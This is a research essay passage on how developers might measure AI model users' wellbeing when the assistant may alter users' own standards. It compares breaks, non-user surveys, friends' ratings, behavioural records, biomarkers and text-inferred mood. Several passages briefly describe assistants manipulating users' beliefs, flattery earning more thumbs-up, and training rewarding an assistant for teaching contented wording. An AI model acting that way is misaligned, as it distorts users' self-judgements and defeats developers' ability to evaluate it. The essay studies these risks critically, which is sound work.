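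A developer could let people revise their lists of standards but keep the old ones, and score the year by both to check any gain against the old standards and the new. When the lists differ, someone has to find out why the person changed her mind, and her explanation may come from the assistant.

### A month off Facebook

People might judge a service more clearly once they have been away from it. The best evidence on this comes from social media. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes an experiment that the economist Hunt Allcott and three co-authors published in 2020. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to give it up for four weeks, and the median answer was $100. Of those who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a random half to stop and let the rest carry on.

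People who stopped using Facebook for a month became happier, less anxious, less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. The improvement was 25–40% as large as the usual gain from therapy. The researchers then asked how much they would want to be paid to spend another month without Facebook. The median answer was about $86, so a better month without Facebook had only slightly reduced how much they valued it.

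Sunstein suggests several explanations and calls them all speculative. People may have started from their earlier figure and adjusted it only a little. The improvement may have been too small for them to remember or to credit to the break. They may not have wanted to be the only one of their friends to stay off. Or Facebook may give people things that wellbeing questions don't cover, such as contact with relatives or political knowledge, which was lower among those who had stopped. If this last explanation is right, an assistant can lower a user's wellbeing score even though she values it highly, and neither the score nor her valuation need be mistaken.

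Valuations also depend on how the question is worded. In Sunstein's own larger survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the site but would want $99 a month to give it up. A fall from $100 to $86 is small compared with that gap.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because everyone took a break, participants couldn't easily tell which group the researchers expected to feel better. Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

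| Experiment | Length of break | Effect on wellbeing | Valuation after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, published in 2020 | Four weeks | 25–40% of the usual gain from therapy | About $86 a month, against $100 before |
| Facebook, published in 2025 | Six weeks, against one | +0.060 SD | Not reported |
| Instagram, published in 2025 | Six weeks, against one | +0.041 SD | Not reported |

The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small, equivalent on average to about four people in a hundred moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Seven earlier experiments, all much smaller, found an average effect of 0.11 SD.

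Phone records from some of the participants showed that people who left Facebook switched to other apps for about three quarters of the time they saved, and people who left Instagram did so for all of it. Someone who gives up one AI assistant could likewise switch to another, so a developer that blocked only its own product might learn little about life without an assistant.

### Two weeks without AI

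Zhao and colleagues blocked participants' access to dozens of AI services for either two weeks or one day, then surveyed them again two weeks after the break ended. By then, most had gone back to using AI, but the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD. The two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, although the groups hadn't differed on these measures when the break ended. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered this last survey, so the results could partly reflect who responded.

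A break from an assistant can change more than the assistant's influence. During these two weeks, people also saw more of others and felt better supported. Suppose Helen stops using her assistant for a fortnight and her answer falls from 7 to 6. She may have gone back to her old standards, or she may just miss the evening chats. If she still answers 7, her new standards may have lasted, or she may really be better off. Asking how she now judges the weeks before the break would be more useful, though her answer would depend on her memory, as the then-test does.

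In the follow-up, the two-week group also reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI afterwards than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups. The records were too variable to rule out a real difference, and they covered only ChatGPT. It is also possible that two weeks of abstinence led people to think of themselves as light users, in which case the break itself changed how they described their lives.

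Zhao and colleagues did not report whether the break changed what people thought AI was worth to them. They also recruited only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. Researchers have asked representative samples of US adults how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026, the median answer was $11.40 but the mean was $124.50, so a minority must have wanted very large sums. A break should test the answers of the users most attached to an assistant, but they are the least likely to take part.

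Another reason the trial is a weak guide to Helen's case is that only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Participants mostly used AI to get things done.

### Which influences would fade

Mood should recover quickly. The relief Helen feels after a reassuring chat may not last until the next afternoon, and in Rutledge's gambling experiment the effect of a surprise faded within a few rounds. Habits weaken too, at least for a time. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, people who had taken a month off the app were still using it less several weeks later.

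A belief doesn't fade just because the person stops talking to whoever suggested it. If Helen thinks the man is busy, she will learn nothing new about him in two weeks without her assistant. She could go on for years believing that long uncertainty is a normal stage of a relationship and that she is unusually patient. Flattery's effect on self-image did not show up after three weeks in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, so some of these changes may be shallower than they seem. But some of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still held them after losing money or friends.

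A break can also lead people to ask someone else for advice, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' trial, and that could correct a belief. If Helen asked a friend about the man, she would probably hear a different account of him. But she has come to think that her friends all rushed into marriage, so she may not ask them or may not believe them.

A break therefore suits a question about mood better than one about life satisfaction, which depends on standards that time away may not restore.

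### People who never used the assistant

A developer could survey people who have never talked to the assistant. If they resemble its users in other ways, their answers show roughly what the users would have said without it. Finding people who resemble the users this closely is difficult.

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, tried to solve this with statistics. An emulated trial analyses ordinary survey data as if people had been randomly assigned to groups, by comparing people who are alike in everything the survey recorded. Among American adults, the researchers found no association between using generative AI several times a week or more and later scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, but they could not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

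This is somewhat reassuring, but the method can't adjust for differences that the survey didn't record. Allcott and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing their experimental results with the usual non-experimental estimates from the same data. The non-experimental estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, sometimes showing a benefit where the experiment showed a harm, or the reverse. Those estimates concerned social media, but people's reasons for using AI are no easier to record.

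Even a perfectly matched group would show only the assistant's total effect through both routes, as the randomized trial of P and Q did. The groups could have the same average PHQ-9 score because two opposite effects cancel out.

Respondents whom AI has not influenced are also becoming harder to find. More than a billion people now use AI, and about 900 million use ChatGPT every week. In the United States, the number of adults who use AI chatbots rose from 98 million to 115 million between July 2025 and March 2026. The remaining non-users probably differ more and more from everyone else, perhaps in age, work or trust in technology.

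Non-users may be affected too. Sunstein reports a study by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and others in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. But they would pay $28 for everybody at their university, themselves included, to be off TikTok, and $10 for everybody to be off Instagram. Many of them evidently thought that other people's use made life worse for anyone who stayed off.

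Assistants could affect non-users in a similar way. Suppose an assistant leaves its users' wellbeing unchanged, but they go out less in the evenings, and the non-users they used to see become lonelier and rate their own wellbeing 0.1 points lower. A comparison would then put the users 0.1 points ahead of the non-users, although the assistant had not improved anyone's wellbeing.

A polling firm could instead give non-users a factual description of Helen's life and ask them how well it is going. Helen's assistant can't have changed their standards, but the facts would have to come from Helen, and strangers can't know how much she minds waiting.

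### Asking a friend

A friend or partner already knows a good deal about Helen's life and can watch it change. Their rating of her wellbeing is called an informant report. Psychologists have used these reports mainly to check whether people's own answers are valid, since, as *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* points out, there is no gold standard to compare those answers with.

Across 44 samples with 8,897 participants, the average correlation between people's ratings of their own wellbeing and informants' ratings was 0.42. Agreement was higher for life satisfaction and happiness than for pleasant feelings, and lowest for unpleasant feelings. It was also higher when researchers asked several informants, used several questions, or studied older people.

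A correlation of 0.42 means that one rating accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other, which is too little to check one user's answer against her friend's. Averages over many users are more useful because individual errors tend to cancel out, provided that informants don't all lean the same way. For personality, *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* pooled 152 samples with 33,033 people and found that the averages of self-ratings and informants' ratings differed by only about 0.04 SD. This may not hold for wellbeing or for close friends. In one study of pairs of friends, people rated each other more favourably than they rated themselves.

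Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to use an assistant or not. After a month, the assistant group's rated wellbeing is 0.30 SD higher than the comparison group's when people rate themselves, but only 0.05 SD higher when their friends rate them.

Friends would report a smaller gain even if the whole improvement were real, because they see less. If a user's own rating correlates with her real wellbeing at 0.8, her friend's rating correlates with it at 0.525, and the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, the ratings will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.42, as in the pooled studies. A real gain of 0.375 SD would then raise users' ratings by 0.30 SD and friends' ratings by about 0.20 SD. The developer should therefore compare the friends' 0.05 with 0.20, not 0.30. With 200 friends in each group, the 95% interval around 0.05 would run from about −0.15 to 0.25, so chance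 alone could explain the shortfall.

If a larger trial gave the same result, several explanations would remain:

| What may have happened | Did users' wellbeing improve? |
|---|---|
| Users came to judge the same lives more generously, and their friends saw no change | No, unless wellbeing consists in the judgement |
| Users worry less when they are alone, which their friends don't see | Yes |
| Friends formed their opinion over years and haven't revised it after a month | Yes |
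| Users spend their evenings with the assistant, and friends who see less of them assume that something is wrong | Possibly |
| Users told their friends that they were happier, and a few friends passed this on | No, and even the 0.05 is not independent evidence |

The developer could rule out some of these. If friends are slow to notice, their ratings should catch up after six months. The developer could also ask friends how often they meet the user, and what they have seen her do rather than how happy they think she is. The first two rows would be the hardest to separate. Friends are worst at judging unpleasant feelings, so relief from private worry is a gain they would be likely to miss, and it would look the same as a change in standards.

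Agreement between a user and her friend would not show that the user's rating is free of the assistant's influence either. Much of what a friend knows about Helen's wellbeing comes from Helen. If she repeats the assistant's account of her life over dinner, saying that she is in a good place and has learned to be patient, her friend may well give her a higher rating, and the assistant will have influenced the friend's survey answer too. Some of the usual correlation of 0.42 could come from conversations like this.

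The friend may use the same assistant. If it has also persuaded her that long uncertainty is normal, she will see little wrong with Helen's situation. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the developer assigns users and not their friends.

Helen would also have to nominate a friend and let a polling firm question that person about her, and she would probably choose someone who approves of how she is living. The loneliest users might have nobody to nominate, and they are among the people a developer most needs to know about. A developer that selected versions of the assistant by friends' ratings would favour those that help people, but also those whose users speak cheerfully about themselves or have dropped the friends who used to argue with them.

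## Behaviour, records and bodily measures

Helen's friend can judge only what she sees and what Helen tells her. A developer who trusts neither woman's opinion could look at Helen's behaviour, official records about her, or how her body is functioning. The aim is still to measure Helen's life rather than her opinion of it.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* explains that when people rate their happiness, they first consider how they feel and then decide which number fits. For Tom, only the second step changed. Researchers can record whether he changes jobs or how long he sleeps without asking him for a number, so that kind of change doesn't affect these measures. Helen's assistant changed the judgement itself, and people act on their judgements, so its influence can also affect measures of her behaviour.

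### Leaving a job, a home or a partner

*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) tested whether satisfaction ratings predict what people do. It used surveys from Germany, the UK and Australia that had questioned the same people every year for two to three decades. The researchers compared people's satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health in one year with "get-me-out-of-here" actions in the next, such as quitting, moving, separating or going into hospital. The less satisfied people were, the more likely they were to act, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It held when the researchers compared each person with themselves in other years.

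In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction rating predicted these events better than a combination of economic and social factors, including income, education and family size. The margins were mostly narrow. For job changes in Germany, the model with the rating explained 10.3% of the variation, compared with 9.0% for the model with the economic and social factors. Both figures include differences between individuals that are unrelated to satisfaction, so the rating's own contribution was smaller.

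Choices that require sacrifice therefore respond to how people feel, at least among people who are able to leave. But an assistant can also produce or prevent these choices by giving advice, since most people in the trial of personal advice said they had followed it. If Helen's assistant told her to leave the man, she might go without feeling any different about him. It could also keep her there without giving any advice, by lowering her expectations. A developer who counted separations would then record a stable relationship and the survey would record a 7, but both results would reflect her lowered expectations.

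Continued use of the assistant is a weaker sign of wellbeing, since people return to things out of habit. An exploratory analysis by Allcott and colleagues suggests that people over 35 accounted for most of the gain from leaving Facebook, and women under 25 for most of the gain from leaving Instagram, so total usage figures would also not show who was worse off. The optional goodbye to a chatbot is similarly limited as evidence of wellbeing, because it measured attachment.

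### Time with other people and time asleep

Phones can record how much people move, roughly when they sleep, how often they have conversations and how many other Bluetooth devices come near. *Improving Depression Severity Prediction from Passive Sensing* reviews research in which the severity of students' depression correlated with their sleep duration, the frequency and length of their conversations, and the number of Bluetooth encounters.

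It is uncertain how strongly phone data correlate with wellbeing. Currey and Torous (2022), in *Digital phenotyping correlations in larger mental health samples*, compared phone data with weekly surveys from 147 students, partly because earlier studies had reported a wide range of correlations. *Well-Being Tracking via Smartphone-Measured Activity and Sleep* reproduced the known relationships of activity and sleep with mood, but its models predicted mood only modestly better than simple baselines, and much better for some people than for others. The results are more promising among patients. Kim, Bein and colleagues (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Passive Sensing of Activity Levels and Behavioral Activation During Psychosocial Interventions*, report that earlier studies of depressed adults found that step counts and time away from home predict relapse and a poor response to therapy.

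An assistant can change how people spend their time without improving it. If it reminds a user to call his friends, he may spend more evenings with them but not enjoy those evenings. Conversely, users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives but did not see less of people, so phone data would have missed the difference.

Sleep is harder to fake than a survey answer. Maya and Helen both answered 7, but a bedside sensor would show that only Maya's nights had improved. The assistant could still affect sleep by recommending an earlier bedtime or by keeping people up late to chat, and the sensor would miss most of what matters to Helen, which happens while she is awake.

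### Employment, prescriptions, hospital visits and deaths

Administrative records require nothing from the user and cover people who would never answer a survey, which matters when most respondents drop out between rounds. Their link with wellbeing is clearest for serious events. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* describes a 2001 study in which people who rated their lives lower had a higher risk of suicide over the next 20 years. In Kaiser and Oswald's data, satisfaction with health predicted hospital stays about as well as the economic and social facts did (13.5% against 13.2% in Germany, and 16.2% against 16.5% in the UK), though respondents reported those stays themselves.

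*Longitudinal associations between well‐being, hair cortisol, and self‐reported health* (Lawes and Eid, 2024) summarises two studies of lifespan. Among nearly 4,000 twins followed for a median of nine years, those with higher wellbeing tended to live longer. The pattern held within pairs of identical twins, so genes and upbringing can't fully explain it. In the other study, researchers counted emotional words in autobiographies that nuns had written at about 22. The nuns who used more positive words tended to live longer, although they all led similar lives.

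A change in respondents' standards would barely affect the number of deaths, but deaths are too rare to be a practical measure. Suppose one user in a hundred dies each year and a better assistant would cut this by a twentieth. A developer would need about 600,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

Prescriptions and doctors' appointments are more common but harder to interpret. If an assistant persuades a depressed man to see his doctor, he may get antidepressants and recover, but the new prescription will look like a sign of worse health. If it persuades him that he has just had a busy month, he gets no prescription and looks healthy in the records. Employment records are also hard to interpret, because an assistant that writes good job applications will raise employment whether or not people like the jobs.

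### Interviews by assessors who don't know who used the assistant

A clinician who does not know which users had the assistant can interview them and score their symptoms on an instrument such as the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* reports that patients' and clinicians' ratings share only about 25% of their variance at the start of a typical depression trial, a correlation of about 0.5. Trials admit only people who are already ill, which narrows the range of scores and probably lowers the correlation.

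Miguel, Harrer and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 91 randomised trials, with 7,250 participants, that used both patient and clinician ratings. Therapy improved depression by 0.75 SD according to patients and 0.87 SD according to clinicians. When the clinicians didn't know who had received therapy, the gap was 0.10 (interval 0.00 to 0.20), and in trials of general adult patients there was no gap.

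The patients knew they had received therapy, so if hope or gratitude had inflated their answers, their own ratings should have shown the larger benefit, but they didn't. This is good evidence against simple exaggeration, although Miguel and colleagues rate its certainty as low and results varied widely between trials.

An interviewer's rating is weaker evidence about a change in standards because the interviewer relies on what the patient tells her. If therapy taught patients to describe their symptoms differently, the interviewer's ratings and the patients' own could shift together, as they did in the placebo trials. The interviewer can also stop being blind to Helen's use of an assistant if Helen says, "My assistant thinks I'm coping well."

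An interview can pick up things that a questionnaire misses. Miguel and colleagues suggest that clinicians may notice changes in behaviour or facial expression, and chronically depressed patients are often slower than their clinicians to recognise that they are improving. A good interviewer would also ask Helen how many hours she slept last night, because her answer would depend less on her standards than if she were asked whether she sleeps well. But a diagnostic interview is designed to detect illness. A user who went from fairly happy to very happy would get the same score, and most users of an assistant aren't depressed.

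### Cortisol and heart rhythm

Cortisol is a hormone that the body releases under stress. Human hair grows about a centimetre a month, so the three centimetres nearest the scalp record cortisol levels over the past three months. Lawes and Eid collected such samples every quarter for a year from German workers who had registered as jobseekers because they expected to lose their jobs. Among the 726 who sent in hair, cortisol had a correlation of −0.03 with life satisfaction and 0.05 with momentary happiness. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero, nor did those with six other aspects of wellbeing.

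Cortisol in saliva or blood was little better as a measure of wellbeing over longer periods. *Diurnal cortisol and mental well-being in middle and older age* pooled four British studies, with up to 7,515 people, and found no association between morning cortisol and wellbeing up to eight years later. People with higher evening cortisol had slightly lower wellbeing, but the link weakened once the researchers allowed for weight, smoking and social position. An AI assistant would struggle to lower someone's cortisol through conversation, but a developer would learn almost nothing about that person's wellbeing from measuring it.

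Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, is a stronger candidate because watches and rings can record it every night. Higher variability at rest usually goes with better health. Schneider, Rominger and Schwerdtfeger (2025), in *Associations Between Positive Affect and Heart Rate Variability*, reviewed 36 studies of 5,501 people and found that positive feelings most often accompanied higher variability, though the results depended on context.

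Resting heart rate variability is weakly linked to mood and stress in everyday life. *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables* (Hernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed five studies. Among 108 adults with type 1 diabetes, variability had a correlation of −0.22 with depressive symptoms. Among 717 office workers, average variability had no significant association with mood, and the correlation with poor sleep was −0.11. Across the five studies, a person's stress and mood on one day generally didn't predict their variability that night or the next morning.

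Heart rate variability differs far more with drinking than with reported stress. In *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, it averaged 63.5 milliseconds when people reported stress and 63.1 when they didn't, but 54.5 after alcohol and 66.2 without it. An assistant that persuaded its users to give up a nightly drink could therefore raise their variability by much more than any change in their feelings would, and a developer might mistake this for a gain in happiness.

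Blood tests for inflammation have a similar problem. *Positive psychological well-being and cardiovascular health* reports that people with higher wellbeing tend to have lower levels of two inflammatory markers, but the findings vary between studies. In one study, the association with a sense of purpose held only for men.

Beliefs can also affect the body. If an assistant convinces someone that tomorrow's job interview will go badly, his heart may race tonight. Even if the belief is false, his anxiety is real, so the measurement is correct. The assistant has changed his wellbeing, and his heart is responding to the fear rather than to how he would describe his life.

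### Mood inferred from words

Estimates of wellbeing from people's writing are most accurate when people are asked to write about their wellbeing. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) asked 608 people to describe their satisfaction with life and the harmony in their lives in their own words. They used a language model to convert the answers into numbers, then used those numbers to predict scores on rating scales. The predictions correlated at 0.80 with scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale, roughly the same as the correlation between people's scores when they take that scale twice.

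That accuracy is also a weakness, because an estimate that closely matches Helen's own rating will also reproduce the assistant's influence on it. If she writes that she has learned to be patient and is in a good place, the software will give her a high score for the same reason that she gives herself one.

Estimates from ordinary social media posts are less accurate. Sametoglu, Pelt and colleagues (2024), in *The value of social media language for the assessment of wellbeing*, found an average correlation with survey scores of 0.33 for individuals and 0.54 for regions.

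Language models can also guess a person's satisfaction from facts about her. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, tried this for 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models were less accurate than conventional statistical methods and made their largest errors in underrepresented places. Newer models still make errors. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) tested six, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on profiles of real survey respondents. Their predictions kept most of the differences between social groups but were too bunched together. Such a method would make the happiest users seem less happy than they are and the unhappiest seem less unhappy.

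Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to derive measures from users' messages over time and eventually use them as a reward in training. They warn that a user who doesn't mention a psychological problem may still have it, and that people adjust their language to the person they are talking to and seem to do much the same with chatbots. After six weeks of evening chats, Helen may describe her evenings in the assistant's vocabulary. If training rewarded contented wording, the assistant would be rewarded for teaching it to her. Recordings of her voice would add tone and pace, which are probably harder to teach than words, but a transcript of those recordings would have the same problem as her messages.

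### How firm the trade-off is

In most of these results, the harder a measure is to influence through people's beliefs, the less it generally reflects how their lives feel to them. Written answers about one's life correlate with a rating scale at about 0.80, friends' ratings correlate with self-ratings at 0.42, and hair cortisol correlates with life satisfaction at about zero.

The correlations exaggerate the pattern because the measure used for comparison is itself a self-report. Two answers from the same person reflect the same standards, so they would agree even if both were wrong. In Lawes and Eid's study, life satisfaction correlated at 0.66 with people's ratings of their own health, and part of that may come from a general tendency to give generous answers, which would not raise a sensor's correlation with life satisfaction.

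Some measures do not fit the trade-off between being hard for an assistant to influence and being closely tied to wellbeing. Social media posts do badly on both, since an assistant can change a user's vocabulary and the posts still reveal less than a friend does. Sleep records do fairly well on both, because they are hard to change through persuasion and bad nights make people miserable. Interviews in which a clinician asks about specific events also do fairly well, but only for people who are ill. Deaths are hard to influence through persuasion and are linked to wellbeing, but few developers could study enough people for long enough to use them. The trade-off is therefore a tendency, which a developer can soften by choosing measures carefully.

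The table compares all the measures. "Reporting route" refers only to changes in how the user judges or describes her life. Advice can directly change many of the other measures.

| Measure | Can influence enter by the reporting route? | Evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | Yes, easily | Gap in life satisfaction between rich and poor Norwegians widened by 21% once incomes were easy to look up | Whether the life or the standard changed |
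| Momentary mood | Less easily | No direct test; expectations changed players' mood in gambling experiments, probably for real | Goals, meaning and anything slow |
| Sense of purpose | Probably | Faith became more important to cancer survivors' sense of meaning during group therapy | Whether the purpose is a good one |
| Symptom scale | Yes, in either direction | Response shift hid improvement in some depression studies and exaggerated it in others | Wellbeing beyond the absence of symptoms |
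| Thumbs-up or rating after a chat | Yes, easily | Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs got more thumbs-up than average | Everything that happens later |
| Delayed question about regret | Yes, while a false belief lasts | Some Claude users kept false beliefs after acting on them at a cost | Harm that the user explains away |
| Rating one's past self again | Yes, through memory | People in three countries remembered having been less happy than they had reported | Real change, if the user's memory is wrong |
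| Ratings of fictional people | Partly | Reasoning, not a trial with assistants | Changes in how the user sees only herself |
| Statistical tests for shifted items | Yes, if every item shifts | Follows from the model's equations | Any influence on the whole scale |
| Goals written in advance | Only in describing the result | No trial with assistants | Goals that the user rightly outgrows |
| Survey after a break | Yes, if beliefs last | Two weeks without AI also changed people's social lives | Whether influence faded or a benefit ended |
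| Survey of non-users | Not for them, but still for the users they are compared with | Comparisons without random assignment misjudged social media in both directions | Differences between those who use AI and those who don't |
| Informant report | Yes, at second hand | Friends learn much of what they know from the user | Private feelings |
| Price for giving up the service | Yes | Users still asked about $86 a month after a better month without Facebook | Benefits and harms that the user doesn't notice |
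| Continued use, or an optional goodbye | Partly | Allcott and colleagues found that people felt slightly better after stopping | Habit and attachment without benefit |
| Costly choices | Yes, because standards guide decisions | Kaiser and Oswald found that satisfaction predicts leaving | Unhappy people who can't leave |
| Time with other people | Hardly | Flattery lowered satisfaction with the same amount of contact | How good the time was |
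| Sleep sensors | Hardly | Phone data reproduced known links with mood | Most of waking life |
| Administrative records | Through decisions to seek help | Reasoning; deaths are the least exposed | Mild or recent changes |
| Clinical interview | Yes, through the patient's account | Miguel and colleagues found no sign that patients exaggerate more than interviewers | Changes among people who aren't ill |
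| Cortisol | Hardly | Lawes and Eid found correlations near zero with satisfaction and happiness | Nearly everything about how life feels |
| Heart-rate variability | Hardly | Hernandez and colleagues found weak links, mostly with clinical symptoms | Day-to-day mood |
| Mood inferred from text | Yes, easily | Kjell and colleagues came close to duplicating self-report | Whatever the user doesn't write |

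### When two measures disagree

An assistant influences different measures in different ways, so a developer can compare them. Researchers already collect suitable combinations of measures. In *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?*, an experiment on restricting digital media, participants filled in surveys, gave blood samples and handed over screenshots of their screen time at the same visits.

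Suppose a developer has three groups of 5,000 people who wear sleep trackers. It gives the groups version A, version B and the old version of its assistant at random. Trials of other kinds of help have shown that when life evaluation really rises by 1 SD, recorded sleep rises by 0.4 SD. (All the figures are invented.) The gains over the old version are:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | +0.10 SD | +0.15 SD |
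| Recorded sleep | +0.04 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Sleep gain to expect if the rise in life evaluation is real | +0.04 SD | +0.06 SD |

Selecting on survey scores would favour B. But B's users sleep 0.07 SD worse than they would if their lives had improved as much as they reported, and chance differences in a trial of this size are typically about 0.02 SD. Something other than a general improvement must have affected their answers or their sleep.

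Two equations make the possibilities clearer:

gain in life evaluation = w + r

gain in recorded sleep = 0.4w + s

The gain through the wellbeing route is w, the gain through the reporting route is r, and any separate effect on sleep, such as from advice about bedtimes, is s. If s is zero, B has made its users' lives slightly worse (w = −0.025) and led them to rate their lives much more generously (r = 0.175). But if B's users stay up late chatting, so that s is −0.07, their gain of 0.15 could come entirely from real improvements in their lives.

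Agreement between the survey and the second measure is also ambiguous. Version A looks honest, but if it tells everyone to go to bed earlier and s is 0.04, its users' lives may not have improved at all. The second measure adds an equation but also another unknown, s. It still helps because s is easier to investigate than r. The developer can search the conversations for advice about sleep and count how many took place after midnight, whereas tools that looked for manipulation in transcripts could barely predict how far people's beliefs had moved. The comparison works best with a measure that the assistant rarely discusses.

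The 0.4 is a weak point because it depends on the kind of help the assistant gives. An assistant that improved its users' friendships might raise their life evaluation without affecting their sleep, which would trigger a false alarm. The developer would need to compare several outcomes before rejecting B.

Two measures can't check each other if the same influence distorts both. If the developer replaced the sleep trackers with software that inferred mood from the messages of B's users, the software might show a gain of about 0.12 SD. That would appear to confirm the survey, but both results could reflect the same change in users' standards. The sleep data can serve as a warning only while the developer keeps them out of training. If the developer selected versions on both survey and sleep scores, it would favour any version that lowered users' expectations and got them to bed early.
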